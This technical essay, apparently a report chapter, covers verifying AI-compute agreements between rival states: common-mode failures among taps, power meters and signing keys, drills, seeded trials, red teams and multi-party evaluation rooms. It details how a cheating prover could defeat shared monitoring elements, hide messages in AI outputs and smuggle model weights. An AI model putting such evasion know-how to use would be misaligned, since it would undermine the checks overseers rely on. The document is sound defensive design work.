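The verifier's source of random numbers can be a shared point of failure. Aumann and Lindell's construction works because a cheater must prepare all the copies before learning which one the other party will open. If one random-number generator picks the tap records to re-examine, the chips to inspect and the dates of the visits, a prover that can predict its output can prepare for all three.

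Stored evidence may restore some deterrence. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can have old tap records re-examined with better software, so a prover that gets past today's checks still risks exposure years later. This protection disappears if the prover subverted the component that made those records.

Even a good chance of detection may not deter cheating. Aumann and Lindell point out that a party will weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating, and may choose to take the risk. A government that expected a secret AI project to give it a decisive lead might accept a high risk of exposure, particularly if it thought the lead would protect it from the consequences.

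The prover might also expect to explain away a detected violation. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the analysis software, and that a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. If the verifier detects 90% of violations but can prove that they were deliberate in only half of those cases, the effective deterrence is 45%. A shared element gives the prover a better excuse, since one faulty gateway could explain strange readings from both the taps and the power meters. But if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, false accusations would soon wreck the agreement.

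Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on an investigation process that ends in a finding of error or malice. Cryptographers have since extended the covert model so that a party that detects cheating also gets a certificate that will convince outsiders. An AI agreement could use something similar, but the certificate should not depend on a key that the measures share, because if that key leaked, the prover could claim that someone had forged the evidence.

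## Test for dependence the list has missed

An estimate of lost confidence covers only the shared elements already found, and the beta factor for the rest is a guess. Testing can replace some of the guesswork. The verifier can remove an element and see what stops working, stage violations, hire outsiders to attack a shared element, and log every disagreement between measures.

### Drills

In a drill, the verifier deliberately removes one element and records which measures stop working. Cloud companies do this to their live services. Netflix, for example, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours.

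The verifier should write down its prediction from the dependency table before each drill, because almost any result can seem to fit afterwards. The installation and the results below are invented.

| Element withdrawn | Expected to stop | Actually stopped | What the list had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor key | Attestation, location check | Both, and the network taps | The facility that re-runs work for the taps accepts only attested chips |
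| Data gateway | Network taps, power metering | Both, and the location check | The chips' replies to the landmarks leave by the same gateway |
| Update service | None | Power metering, after nine days | The meters stop recording if they cannot renew a software licence |

An hour-long drill would have missed the dependence on the licence. The withdrawal should therefore last longer than any stored approval remains valid, and ideally as long as the devices normally run unattended. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues) describes a similar rule for nuclear monitoring equipment. The IAEA typically runs an unattended system at its headquarters for 90 days before installing it, because that is how long the system will run between inspectors' visits.

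A measure that loses something it needs can report a fault, stop reporting, or keep reporting passes. The last is the most serious. If the verifier revokes a key and a measure still accepts signatures made with it, the measure isn't checking for revocation, and a stolen key would keep working even after it was revoked.

Drills also show whether the verifier's staff notice a failure. Monitoring equipment usually reports on its own condition, such as its battery level and any signs of tampering. IAEA technicians review these reports daily for remotely monitored systems, with a possible delay of up to three working days, according to the agency's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). A verifier could set a similar limit and count a drill as failed if nobody raises the alarm in time.

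The drill results should be kept confidential. The IAEA withholds some equipment reports until a repair is complete, because an adversary who learned of a dead backup battery would know that cutting the main power might disable the equipment. A list of what stops when the gateway goes down is at least as useful to a cheating prover. The prover will see much of the drill anyway, since it happens in the prover's building, and the measures that stop can't detect cheating while it lasts. The verifier can choose the date at random and keep inspectors on site throughout, or run the longest drills on a copy of the installation in its own building.

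Drills that switch off a component reveal only what a measure needs in order to run. They can't test for dependence on the same foundry, the same licensed circuit or a misunderstanding that two programmers share, because nobody can switch those off. Disconnecting the gateway also doesn't show whether a corrupted gateway could forge data from both the taps and the meters.

### Staged violations

A seeded trial tests the measures by carrying out a violation, such as an undeclared training run of a harmless model. The prover and a few of the verifier's officials arrange it without telling the analysts who read the data when it will happen. Most of the days the analysts examine should contain no violation, or they will learn to expect one. Both sides should also deposit a sealed description of each staged violation with a third party beforehand, so that a prover caught cheating cannot claim that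 the violation was part of the trials.

For each trial, the verifier records which measures raised an alarm. Suppose that in 1,000 trials the taps miss 100 violations and the power meters also miss 100. If their misses are independent, the meters should miss about a tenth of the 100 violations the taps missed, giving about 10 joint misses. The standard deviation is about three, so up to about 16 joint misses could easily occur by chance. Forty would be strong evidence of dependence. The meters would then have missed 40% of the violations the taps missed, but fewer than 7% of those the taps caught. Knight and Leveson made the same kind of comparison for separately written programs.

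Forty joint misses do not prove that the two devices share a part. Suppose the verifier sorts the same trials by the size of the staged training run:

| Staged violation | Trials | Missed by taps | Missed by meters | Joint misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | 200 | 90 | 90 | 40.5 |
| Large training runs | 800 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

Here the measures are independent within each group, yet the total is still about 41 because both are worse at detecting small runs. Replacing a supplier would not change that. If the joint misses were spread evenly over large and small runs, a shared part would be a likelier explanation, and the verifier could check whether the misses cluster on particular dates, sites or batches of equipment. In either case the verifier should quote the worst figure. The measures jointly miss 4% of all the staged violations but 20% of the small runs,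 and a cheating prover would choose a small run if that were enough for its purpose.

### How many trials are enough

If each trial has a chance p of producing a joint miss, the chance that it does not is 1 − p. The chance that n independent trials all produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a joint-miss rate of p = 1% and n = 300 trials, the chance of at least one joint miss is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 300 trials produce no joint miss, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the joint-miss rate is below 1%. The table shows how the number of clean trials needed grows as the rate gets smaller. The 50% and 90% columns match the IAEA's medium and high verification levels for random sampling.

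| Joint-miss rate to rule out | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Three independent measures that each catch 90% of violations should together miss only 0.1%. Confirming that rate with one staged violation a day would take more than eight years. Replaying recorded data through the analysis software is much faster, but it tests only that step, not the sensors, keys or links.

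The conclusion also holds only for the kinds of violation staged. Three hundred trials of secret training on declared chips provide no information about training in a hidden building. If the verifier divides the 300 trials equally among three kinds of violation and sees no joint miss, it can rule out only joint-miss rates above about 3% for each kind.

Kimpson's experiment was a seeded trial of one measure, a power monitor. The monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes, which supports a miss rate below about 1.6% if the episodes count as independent trials. But it missed all 188 when part of its reference recording was wrong, so a verifier has to test the system as installed, with the reference it will use. The verifier also has to run a second measure on the same episodes to count how often both miss.

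Seeded trials are least likely to reveal a flaw that someone must exploit deliberately. If company L's signing block contains such a flaw, the block will still work properly in every trial unless the people staging the violations also attack it. Without such attacks, three thousand clean trials would leave the 5% chance of a usable flaw almost unchanged.

### Red teams

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. Nuclear inspectors have long used something similar. The IAEA requires a vulnerability assessment, by its own staff, outside experts or both, before it authorises equipment for use. Haddal and colleagues add that the reviewers work under a different national support programme from the one developing the equipment. They recommend another review after every modification, because a change can introduce a new weakness.

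Such testing can cover a lot of equipment. The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had assessed hundreds of security seals and cargo security programmes in 13 years, according to *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005). Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. The team also recommended adversarial assessments as a practical way to improve nuclear safeguards in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues).

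These assessments mostly concern one type of device, which is not enough to find common-mode failures. The teams assigned to the tap and the power meter may each treat the gateway as someone else's responsibility. The verifier should therefore assign at least one team to each important shared element and ask that team how many measures it can defeat through that element alone. For the data gateway, the team would succeed if both the taps and the meters reported a pass during a staged violation. Its report should include the money, time and inside help it needed, so that the verifier can compare cut sets.

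The team should have no ties to the element's supplier. In an agreement between rivals, each side will probably want its own team, and comparing the two teams' findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in the gateway, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, there are 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14, so about six remain. This assumes the teams search independently. If they have similar training and find the same flaws easy, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

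A clean test result can also mislead. Haddal and colleagues warn that an adversary may use the testing phase to hide a compromised system, by letting it perform as intended until the owner trusts it. They add that most equipment is fairly safe once its owner controls access to it, but safeguards equipment operates in the facilities of the party under inspection. A red team should therefore also test devices that have spent months at the prover's site. Authorising new nuclear equipment can take several years, and by then the original review may not reflect current methods of attack.

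AI verification has fewer working systems to attack so far. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* was still estimating the cost of a demonstration device, which it put at roughly a few months' pay for a small engineering team. Cankaya writes that the design's redundant processors still need engineering validation and red-teaming, and that it is unclear how to send an alarm securely when two of them disagree. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments on memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a computer's memory with random data to show that the memory holds nothing else. It is also studying whether taps can split the light on very fast links without disrupting them.

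Cankaya hopes that critics will attack the architecture on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. That is a good stage to look for shared elements, because reviewers can find a key that two measures share, and the key is easy to replace before anyone has built the devices.

### Disagreements between measures

Ordinary operation also provides evidence. Each time one measure raises an alarm and another finds nothing wrong in the same period, the verifier should record the time, both sets of readings and the eventual explanation. In Cankaya's design, each party evaluates a sample of the prover's records on its own computer. If their verdicts differ, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

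Too few disagreements between measures can be a warning. If the taps and the power meters each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, independently, they should disagree on about 20 days in 1,000. If they never disagree in that time, their false-alarm rates may be lower than the verifier thought, both may follow the same faulty input, or both may have stopped working and report a pass whatever happens. If only one had stopped, the other's false alarms would still produce about ten disagreements. The verifier can stage a small violation to identify a measure that no longer responds.

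The log should include small errors as well as alarms. If the timestamps from the taps and the meters both jump by 0.4 seconds on the same afternoon, the two devices probably take their time from the same clock, even if the suppliers' documents indicate otherwise. The verifier should store the log somewhere that does not depend on the gateway or any other element that the log might reveal to be shared.

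### Which past verdicts become doubtful

Suppose a red team shows that a prover could have used the gateway to alter data from the taps and the meters. The verifier then has to decide which earlier verdicts it can still rely on. It can work through the records in this order:

1. Find the last date on which someone showed that the element was sound. The doubtful period starts then, even if the discovery came two years later.
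2. Use the corrected dependency table to list every verdict since that date that relied on the element, including indirect uses such as a reference recording.
3. Separate the verdicts that other, unaffected measures support from those that have no other support.
4. Re-check what the stored evidence allows, starting with the verdicts that have no other support.

If a component critical to a device's security has been compromised, the IAEA cannot authenticate the device's data or use it to draw conclusions. A verifier should apply the same rule to a shared element, although it will lose the results of several measures at once. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, three passes reduced the suspicion of a violation from 20% to 1.3%. If the verifier learns that the prover had a working way through L's block the whole time, those passes are no longer evidence of compliance, and the suspicion returns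 to 20%.

Stored evidence can recover some of the loss. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can choose any past traffic fingerprint and require the prover to submit the matching data it stored. If the data are missing or do not match, the prover fails outright. If re-running the declared work gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical problem, so an investigation follows.

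The usefulness of re-checking depends on which step failed:

| What was faulty | Can stored evidence repair the verdict? |
|---|---|
| Analysis software or alarm threshold | Yes, by running corrected software on the original data |
| Reference recording | Usually, if the verifier can make a sound recording on the same model of chip |
| Gateway | Yes, if the devices signed or fingerprinted the data before the gateway received them |
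| Sensor or signing key | No, because the stored record may itself be false |

An agreement should therefore require the prover to keep the data for at least the longest likely delay before anyone discovers a flaw. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a large group of inference servers outputs about one terabyte a day, or about 365 terabytes a year. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps allows for total traffic up to 100 times as large as the model's own inputs and outputs, so a year's storage might reach tens of petabytes. The prover could store less by keeping only what it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly, but a fault in the reproduction would look like a missing record.

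### Rebuilding the baseline

Nuclear inspectors rely on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) explains as ensuring that nothing changes between inspections. They count and measure the material once, then use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched it since. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the count may still be right, but the inspectors can no longer show that it is.

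When a seal or camera has a problem, the usual remedy is to verify the material again. The IAEA notes that such a problem does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material, and that verifying the material settles the matter. Where repeating the measurements would be difficult, the agency normally uses two containment or surveillance measures. In the AI installation, the equivalent of verifying the material again is to recount and identify the chips behind a broken seal, without relying on a key that is in doubt.

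This remedy has limits, as Iran's case shows. In June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and how many it had, and of its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. IAEA (2025) states that restoring this knowledge "will not be possible".

Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By that November, the agency had also lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material previously declared at the affected sites, according to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). The main concern was about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. A year later the agency still could not confirm that Iran hadn't diverted any of the material, according to The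 Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but not the bombed sites, and the agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" that would let them return. Lawfare argues that negotiators will have to resolve what happened during the gaps, and that keeping the new baseline current will take more intrusive inspections than the 2015 deal allowed.

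If a state grants access, inspectors can remeasure the nuclear material that still exists, but they may never be able to work out how many centrifuges the state built while nobody was watching. Similarly, inspectors can recount AI chips, but they cannot observe last month's computation, and someone may have carried a finished model out on a storage drive.

Rebuilding the baseline at an AI site would therefore start with the chips, their software and a new set of keys. The verifier could then wipe the machines' memory to clear anything left from the gap. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of several hundred chips, and hours for its storage drives. The verifier must make sure the machines cannot fetch the random data used in the wipe from elsewhere, and storage may contain hidden spare capacity that the wipe does not reach.

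If the cluster of 10,000 chips in the compute-accounting example went unobserved for 30 days, it could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations while running at half its theoretical maximum. Unless stored traffic or another measure accounts for those operations, the verifier should count all of them as possible undeclared training when it checks whether the prover has exceeded a limit.

### Malfunction or cheating

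An agreed investigation has to end in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya leaves its design open as a partly political question, but cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The IAEA's categories are a starting point. An "issue" needs clarification or follow-up. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors or their equipment observe, and it may have an innocent cause. An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion. Evidence of tampering can be an anomaly, and so can refusing inspectors access they are entitled to, so a state cannot end an inquiry by keeping them out.

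For a failure that affects several measures at one site, the investigators could compare the following evidence:

| Evidence | Suggests malfunction | Suggests cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Other sites with the same part | They have the same fault, including sites the verifier runs | Only this site has it |
| Sealed spare from the same batch | It fails under the same conditions | It works normally |
| First report | The prover reported the fault at once | The verifier discovered it later |
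| Timing | Unrelated to the chips' workload | Coincides with unexplained activity |
| Access | Inspectors can examine the device promptly | The device is missing or the prover delays the visit |

None of these is conclusive. A prover could promptly report a failure it had caused deliberately, and a real design flaw might appear only in one building because of the heat there.

The verifier can test the timing of failures statistically. Suppose the gateway fails five times in a year, and four of the failures occur during the 10% of hours when the site's total power draw is unusually high. If the failures were unrelated to power draw, the chance of four or more falling in those hours would be about 1 in 2,200. But an overloaded machine may fail more often without any tampering, so the verifier can check whether gateways at other busy sites fail under similar loads.

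The two sides should also agree in advance on a tolerated fault rate. Cankaya proposes one to protect the prover, because a malicious device installed by the verifier could leak one bit of secret information each time it failed on purpose. The verifier needs a limit too. If honest equipment produces an average of two random faults a month, six or more will occur in about 1.7% of months. A compliant site would exceed a limit of five about once every five years, so exceeding it is reasonable grounds for an inspection but not for an accusation. The limit should also cover total downtime, because a prover could stay within five faults a month and make each one last for days.

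## Redesign so that measures do not fail together

Once the verifier knows which elements its measures share, it can replace those elements or work around them. Nuclear inspectors and reactor engineers had rules for this long before anyone proposed verifying AI chips.

### Two devices with no common way to fail

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary describes two ways to add a second device. Inspectors can back up a camera with a similar one in case the first breaks down. Or they can use dual containment and surveillance, in which two devices cover every plausible route for diverting material and must be "functionally independent", with no tampering or failure mode in common. The agency's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance.

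A dual system passes only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data match the operator's declarations, and neither device shows signs of tampering, so an interruption in the building's lighting is enough to spoil a result. It would blind two cameras at once, but a seal would keep working because it doesn't need light.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary no longer includes the phrase about common tampering and failure modes. An AI agreement should use the older wording, because otherwise a prover could meet a requirement for two devices by installing two identical ones.

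For secret training on declared chips, no two measures in the invented installation would pass the 2001 test. In the worst case, attestation, the taps and the power meters all depend on company L's signing block.

An extra measure can also fail together with the existing one if the verifier economises on it. Cankaya proposes memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence alongside the taps. The verifier asks a machine to return part of the data it supposedly holds and times the reply, because data fetched from another machine takes longer to arrive. The challenges could come from slightly modified taps, which would be cheap, or from one probe per server, which would be expensive. With the cheap version, both measures would depend on the same taps.

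### Kinds of diversity

Engineers who review US reactors have long sorted diversity into six kinds. The examples below apply them to AI verification.

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach to the same job | A tap with fixed circuits and a tap that runs software |
| Equipment | The manufacturer or model | Taps from two companies |
| Function | What the system does | Recording traffic and counting chips |
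| Signal | The physical quantity measured | Power draw and network traffic |
| Software | The program and the team that wrote it | Two programs that analyse the same recording |
| Human | The people who design, install or test | Separate crews for the taps and the meters |

Some kinds of diversity help more than others. Buying from two companies does not protect against a flaw in a licensed circuit that both use, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Miller's model suggests that the benefit comes from combining methods that tend to fail on different cases, so measuring a different signal should help more.

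The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* uses experience from nuclear and other industries to establish which combinations of diversity strategies are acceptable. However, the IAEA found that countries set different criteria for the backup systems that act when a reactor's protection system fails, and had not agreed on how much diversity is adequate.

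### The US rule for digital safety systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its policy on common-mode failure in digital reactor controls in 1993. Applicants had to analyse each postulated common-mode failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis, and provide a diverse means of protection if the failure could disable a safety function. The NRC expanded this policy in *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). Applicants may now use "risk-informed approaches" instead of the older method or alongside it. These approaches consider how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do.

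The NRC later issued guidance for its reviewers in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). In the process the NRC describes, an applicant identifies the common-cause failures its system might have, addresses them, and evaluates how any it has not prevented would affect the plant.

A verifier should copy the process but keep the older, stricter rule. The newer option suits an industry with decades of failure records, which AI verification lacks, and a cheating prover will look for unlikely flaws. If the failure of one element can defeat every measure, the agreement should require a different measure as a backup, however unlikely that failure is estimated to be.

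### The Secure Gateway Device

Two rival governments may never find a processor that both trust. Some recent designs avoid needing one by using passive fibre splitters, which divide the light in one cable between two cables. The simplest kind is two glass cores fused together. It has no electronics to corrupt, and Cankaya says inspectors can check it with a microscope.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, splitters are part of a Secure Gateway Device on the link between the data centre and the outside world. Outgoing traffic goes through five steps:

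1. Before any traffic arrives, the prover and the verifier each generate a list of random values and commit to it, which fixes the list without revealing it. Both then reveal their lists and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the prover has 1011 and the verifier has 0110, the result is 1101. This joint coin flip is random as long as either side's list is.
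2. A processor called an active warden writes these values into the parts of each packet's header that a sender could otherwise fill with a hidden message. Both sides see the output through splitters and can check that the warden used the right values.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message.
4. A processor that the verifier relies on computes a fingerprint of the contents of each group of packets.
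5. A device that the prover controls sends the fingerprints on to the verifier with their timing smoothed out. Through one splitter the prover confirms that only correct fingerprints are leaving. Through another, the verifier's processor confirms that the prover's device has not changed them.

Neither side can control the random numbers alone, which removes one shared element that a single generator would create. The same method could choose which stored records to re-examine, once the prover has committed to them. The verifier should choose the dates of surprise inspections on its own, because the prover would learn any dates chosen by this method.

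The splitters protect each side from the other, but they do not give the verifier a second way to catch cheating. If the prover has subverted the verifier's fingerprint processor, the prover's splitter will show it that the fingerprints are false, but the prover will have no reason to report this. The verifier therefore needs its own redundancy, which it could get by comparing the outputs of the several simple devices that Cankaya wants in each tap.

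Two honest processors can also agree on a fingerprint and still miss a violation, because the traffic they correctly record can include a message hidden in the wording of a permitted AI answer. The design's developers estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a short piece of text) could remain hidden when re-running tolerates small rounding differences. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes a fully busy cluster and a prover in control of every answer. Adding a third or fourth fingerprint processor would not reduce the leak, but exact re-running, which happens elsewhere in the system, would. The device also depends on there being no other route for data to leave the cluster.

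### Three computers that must agree

Cankaya's architecture handles the re-running in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre. The room contains at least three trusted computing bases, a term for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a check to be valid. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. A check goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends in the fingerprints it wants to examine, over a link that carries data in only one direction.
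2. The prover supplies the stored data behind those fingerprints, and splitters give every base the same copy.
3. Each base checks that the data match the fingerprints, re-runs the declared work and screens it against the rules.
4. The bases compare their verdicts. If all of them agree, a very short result leaves the room, and both sides see it. Otherwise nothing leaves.

The prover cannot use its own base to force a false pass, because the verifier's base would give a different result. For the same reason, the verifier cannot use its base to leak secrets in the result. But against a cheating prover, three bases provide only two checks, because the prover can make its own base pass anything.

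Suppose the other two bases each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the prover can use. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both bases have one is 0.25%. Now suppose that both bases use the same library, and that 2 percentage points of each 5% come from the chance of a usable flaw in that library. Each base then has about a 3.1% chance of a separate flaw. The chance that the prover can defeat both bases, and therefore the room, is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031², or about 2.1%, which is about eight times the chance when the flaws are unrelated.

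Cankaya acknowledges that the security of the arrangement "hinges on the different devices not having the same vulnerabilities", so the devices need independently sourced components and should share little code or architecture. That is hard for machines that re-run AI work, since few companies make fast AI chips.

Cankaya's partial solution is to split each base into a small, simple computer that its owner trusts and a fast AI chip that nobody needs to trust. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the result the prover declared, so the chip can match that result only by doing the calculation. This works less well for the screening in step 3, because a corrupted chip can answer "yes" when asked whether the work was permitted, without calculating anything, and will usually be right. The verifier could mix in examples of forbidden work to catch a chip that always gives the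 same answer.

### N-variant systems

The idea of withholding an output until different versions agree comes partly from N-variant systems, which researchers at the University of Virginia described in 2006. N-version programming relies on separate teams happening to make different mistakes. An N-variant system instead runs variants of one program that differ in a deliberately chosen way, so that an input that subverts one should make another behave differently. For example, two variants can keep their data at memory addresses that never overlap. An attack that depends on a particular address can then work in only one of them, and comparing the two exposes it.

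This argument is stronger than hoping for independence, but it covers only the kind of attack that the variants were built to respond to differently. All the variants will share any error in the program's logic. In a verification room, changing memory addresses would not fix a rule that permits some forbidden training.

The hardware has to differ too. SAFER PATH, a system intended to compute safely on processors that might contain hidden malicious circuits, relies on physically different processors. According to Cankaya, its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip. This setup can demonstrate the comparison between cores, but not the protection that different processors are supposed to provide.

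### One audited design or several

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting a guarantee processor beside each AI chip to monitor how the prover uses it, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The design, called flexHEG, would be open source so that anyone could examine it. One standard design could then be used everywhere, and its rules could be changed through updates.

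A single design can be tested more thoroughly, which is the advantage Kütt and colleagues see in a common inspection platform. When anyone finds a flaw, it is repaired everywhere. Some designs are small enough for thorough testing to be realistic. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" checks the work of an untrusted processor before any output leaves. Its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which makes it feasible to prove mathematically that it is correct. Arms control has precedents too, including CIVET, which analysed warhead measurements using jointly developed software on simple hardware.

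In 1998 the IAEA standardised its surveillance cameras on one digital module, the DCM 14, and built five camera systems on it to replace a mixture of film, video and early digital equipment. An Australian team evaluated the module, according to Richter's *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* (2008). The change simplified repairs and training, but it also made all five systems depend on the same module. This dependency was spreading beyond cameras, because the developers of a new radiation monitor planned to use a similar method to authenticate its data. Richter estimated that custom equipment takes at least four to five years to design, test and approve, so a serious flaw in the module could have left inspectors without a replacement for years.

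Cankaya disputes the assumption that rivals could ever trust one complex chip and recommends that researchers give efforts that rely on it much lower priority. With flexHEG, a hidden flaw in the guarantee processor would defeat the check on every chip that used the processor, at every site.

The case for several designs depends on how much review each gets. Suppose a new design has a 40% chance of containing a flaw the prover can use, and each year of expert review halves that chance. The verifier has six years of review available. It can use them all on one design or split them between two, both of which the prover would have to defeat.

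| Assumption | One design | Two designs |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws unrelated | 0.6% | 0.25% |
| Flaws unrelated, but reviewers need two of the years to learn each design | 2.5% | 4% |
| As in the first row, plus a 1% chance of a usable flaw in a part that both designs share | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Two designs are better than one only if reviewers can get started quickly and the designs really are separate. The prover has a further objection, because any device that handles its data might leak it. The prover must defeat both devices to cheat, but the verifier can steal secrets by exploiting either one. In the first row, each of the two designs has a 5% chance of a flaw. If flaws that let the verifier steal secrets are equally likely, the chance of a leak is 9.8% with two designs, compared with 0.6% with one well-reviewed design.

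Requiring the devices to agree before a result is released removes part of this problem, since a device cannot put secrets into a result that the others would reject. A device could still leak secrets in other ways, such as by radio. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter, because the evaluation computers handle model weights and customer data. Adding designs to the room therefore requires isolating it more strictly.

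Using different designs at different sites is a poor compromise because it does not make cheating harder. If half the sites use design A and half use design B, a prover that can defeat A can do its forbidden work at the A sites. The mix would keep verification working at half the sites when someone finds a flaw in one design, but to make cheating harder, both designs have to check the same work.

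### When the devices disagree

Every additional device can also cause a false alarm. Cankaya considers random checking useful once the verifier can run hundreds to thousands of checks in each audit period. Suppose there are 1,000 checks in a period and each base makes a random error once in 10,000 checks. The chance of at least one error is 9.5% with one base and 26% with three. Each error stops a result and opens an investigation.

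Letting two bases outvote the third would reduce the stoppages, but the prover's base and a corrupted third-party base could then outvote the verifier's, so requiring unanimity is safer. If the third party's base agrees with one of the others, that is useful evidence for investigators, but it should not decide the outcome.

Many honest disagreements would come from rounding. AI chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two bases could therefore re-run the same work correctly and get different answers. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the chip model, the exact model weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Software can use this record to reproduce the original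 rounding on different hardware, which Cankaya has demonstrated for a model with four billion parameters.

Reproducing the rounding is much better than telling the bases to ignore small differences, because hidden messages fit inside that tolerance. But all three bases could easily end up running the same copy of the program that does this, and a flaw in it may then make them agree on a wrong answer. Each party should write its own version, or at least test its copy independently, and the three can practise on harmless work until their results agree.

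### What stays shared

Some dependencies will remain after the redesign, and the verifier should keep them in the dependency table.

The specification is a shared point of failure. All three machines have to produce identical output, so they must follow the same format and the same definition of a violation. If that definition omits a technique that should be forbidden, all three will permit it, and so would a fourth. The remedy is still to have a separate reviewer check the rules.

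Both sides' checks also rely on the same splitters and cables. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to remove an optical part at short notice and take it to a laboratory, with a spare ready to replace it. A splitter gives both sides the same light, but each side still needs a transceiver with a complex processor to turn the light into data. If the prover and the verifier buy the same model of transceiver, it becomes another shared element, even though the splitter was chosen because it has no electronics.

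Feeding data into the evaluation room creates another shared dependency. The three bases rely on one transmitter, because the data must be sent before a splitter can copy it for them. Checking the data against the earlier fingerprints should reveal most changes, but the instructions and the screening software must also enter the room. Cankaya lists this as an open question, along with how to supply the room with power.

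All the equipment in the building depends on physical guards. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters. A prover who can work on the equipment unobserved might defeat devices from three suppliers one after another. Using guards with different employers and backgrounds makes it less likely that one bribe or order will compromise the whole team.

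### People as the most different check

Interviews and whistleblower offices should not fail for the same reasons as a tap or a meter, because they differ from the technical layers in nearly all six ways listed in the diversity table. An engineer who helped run a forbidden project knows about it regardless of what the signing keys, clocks and gateways recorded. However, interviews and whistleblower offices are less likely to detect a violation that few people know about.

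The verifier can lose this advantage through poor planning. An employee who knows only what the attestation dashboard showed will repeat its errors, so interviewers should ask what people did and saw themselves. If the guards who protect the taps are also the verifier's main witnesses, one act of intimidation affects both layers. The prover should not supply the interpreters, the telephone line or the interview room.

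Government pressure is harder to design around because a government can pressure staff and suppliers at the same time. Staff who have moved abroad or left the project are worth including for that reason, although their knowledge will be older.

### Where to spend a limited budget

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The verifier will therefore have to choose which measures to pay for, and guarding comes first because every device in the building needs it.

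The next four changes are fairly cheap. The table below applies them, one after another, to secret training on declared chips in the invented installation. It uses the worst case from the supplier check and assumes that the guarding holds. It also assumes that the power meters' reference recording and the re-running for the taps initially depend on attestation.

| Change, added to those above it | Smallest combination that still defeats the system |
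|---|---|
| No change | The vendor key, L's signing block or foundry F alone |
| Make the reference recording under inspectors' control, and re-run work on chips the verifier owns | L's block or foundry F alone |
| Add staff interviews and a whistleblower office | L's block or foundry F, plus the staff layer |
| Stop relying on the data gateway | L's block, plus the staff layer |
| Replace the signing chip in the power meters with one that lacks L's block | Three elements, such as L's block, the reference recording and the staff layer |

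The staff layer also helps against a hidden building, especially alongside chip production records. None of the other changes do.

Nuclear monitoring shows how to stop relying on the gateway. In the systems Richter describes, each sensor unit authenticates its data and stores a copy. The communication links and computers after it can then be ordinary commercial products, because tampering would be detectable and an outage would lose no data. The planned radiation monitor could store five days of data. The taps and meters should also sign and store their data, and the verifier should check the signatures in its own building.

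After these changes, the verifier can pay for three different bases in the evaluation room. These are affordable because they check only a small sample, and Cankaya thinks the room might need as few as three server racks. Second designs for the taps come later because every monitored link would need one, and their value depends on the separate suppliers and review time discussed above.

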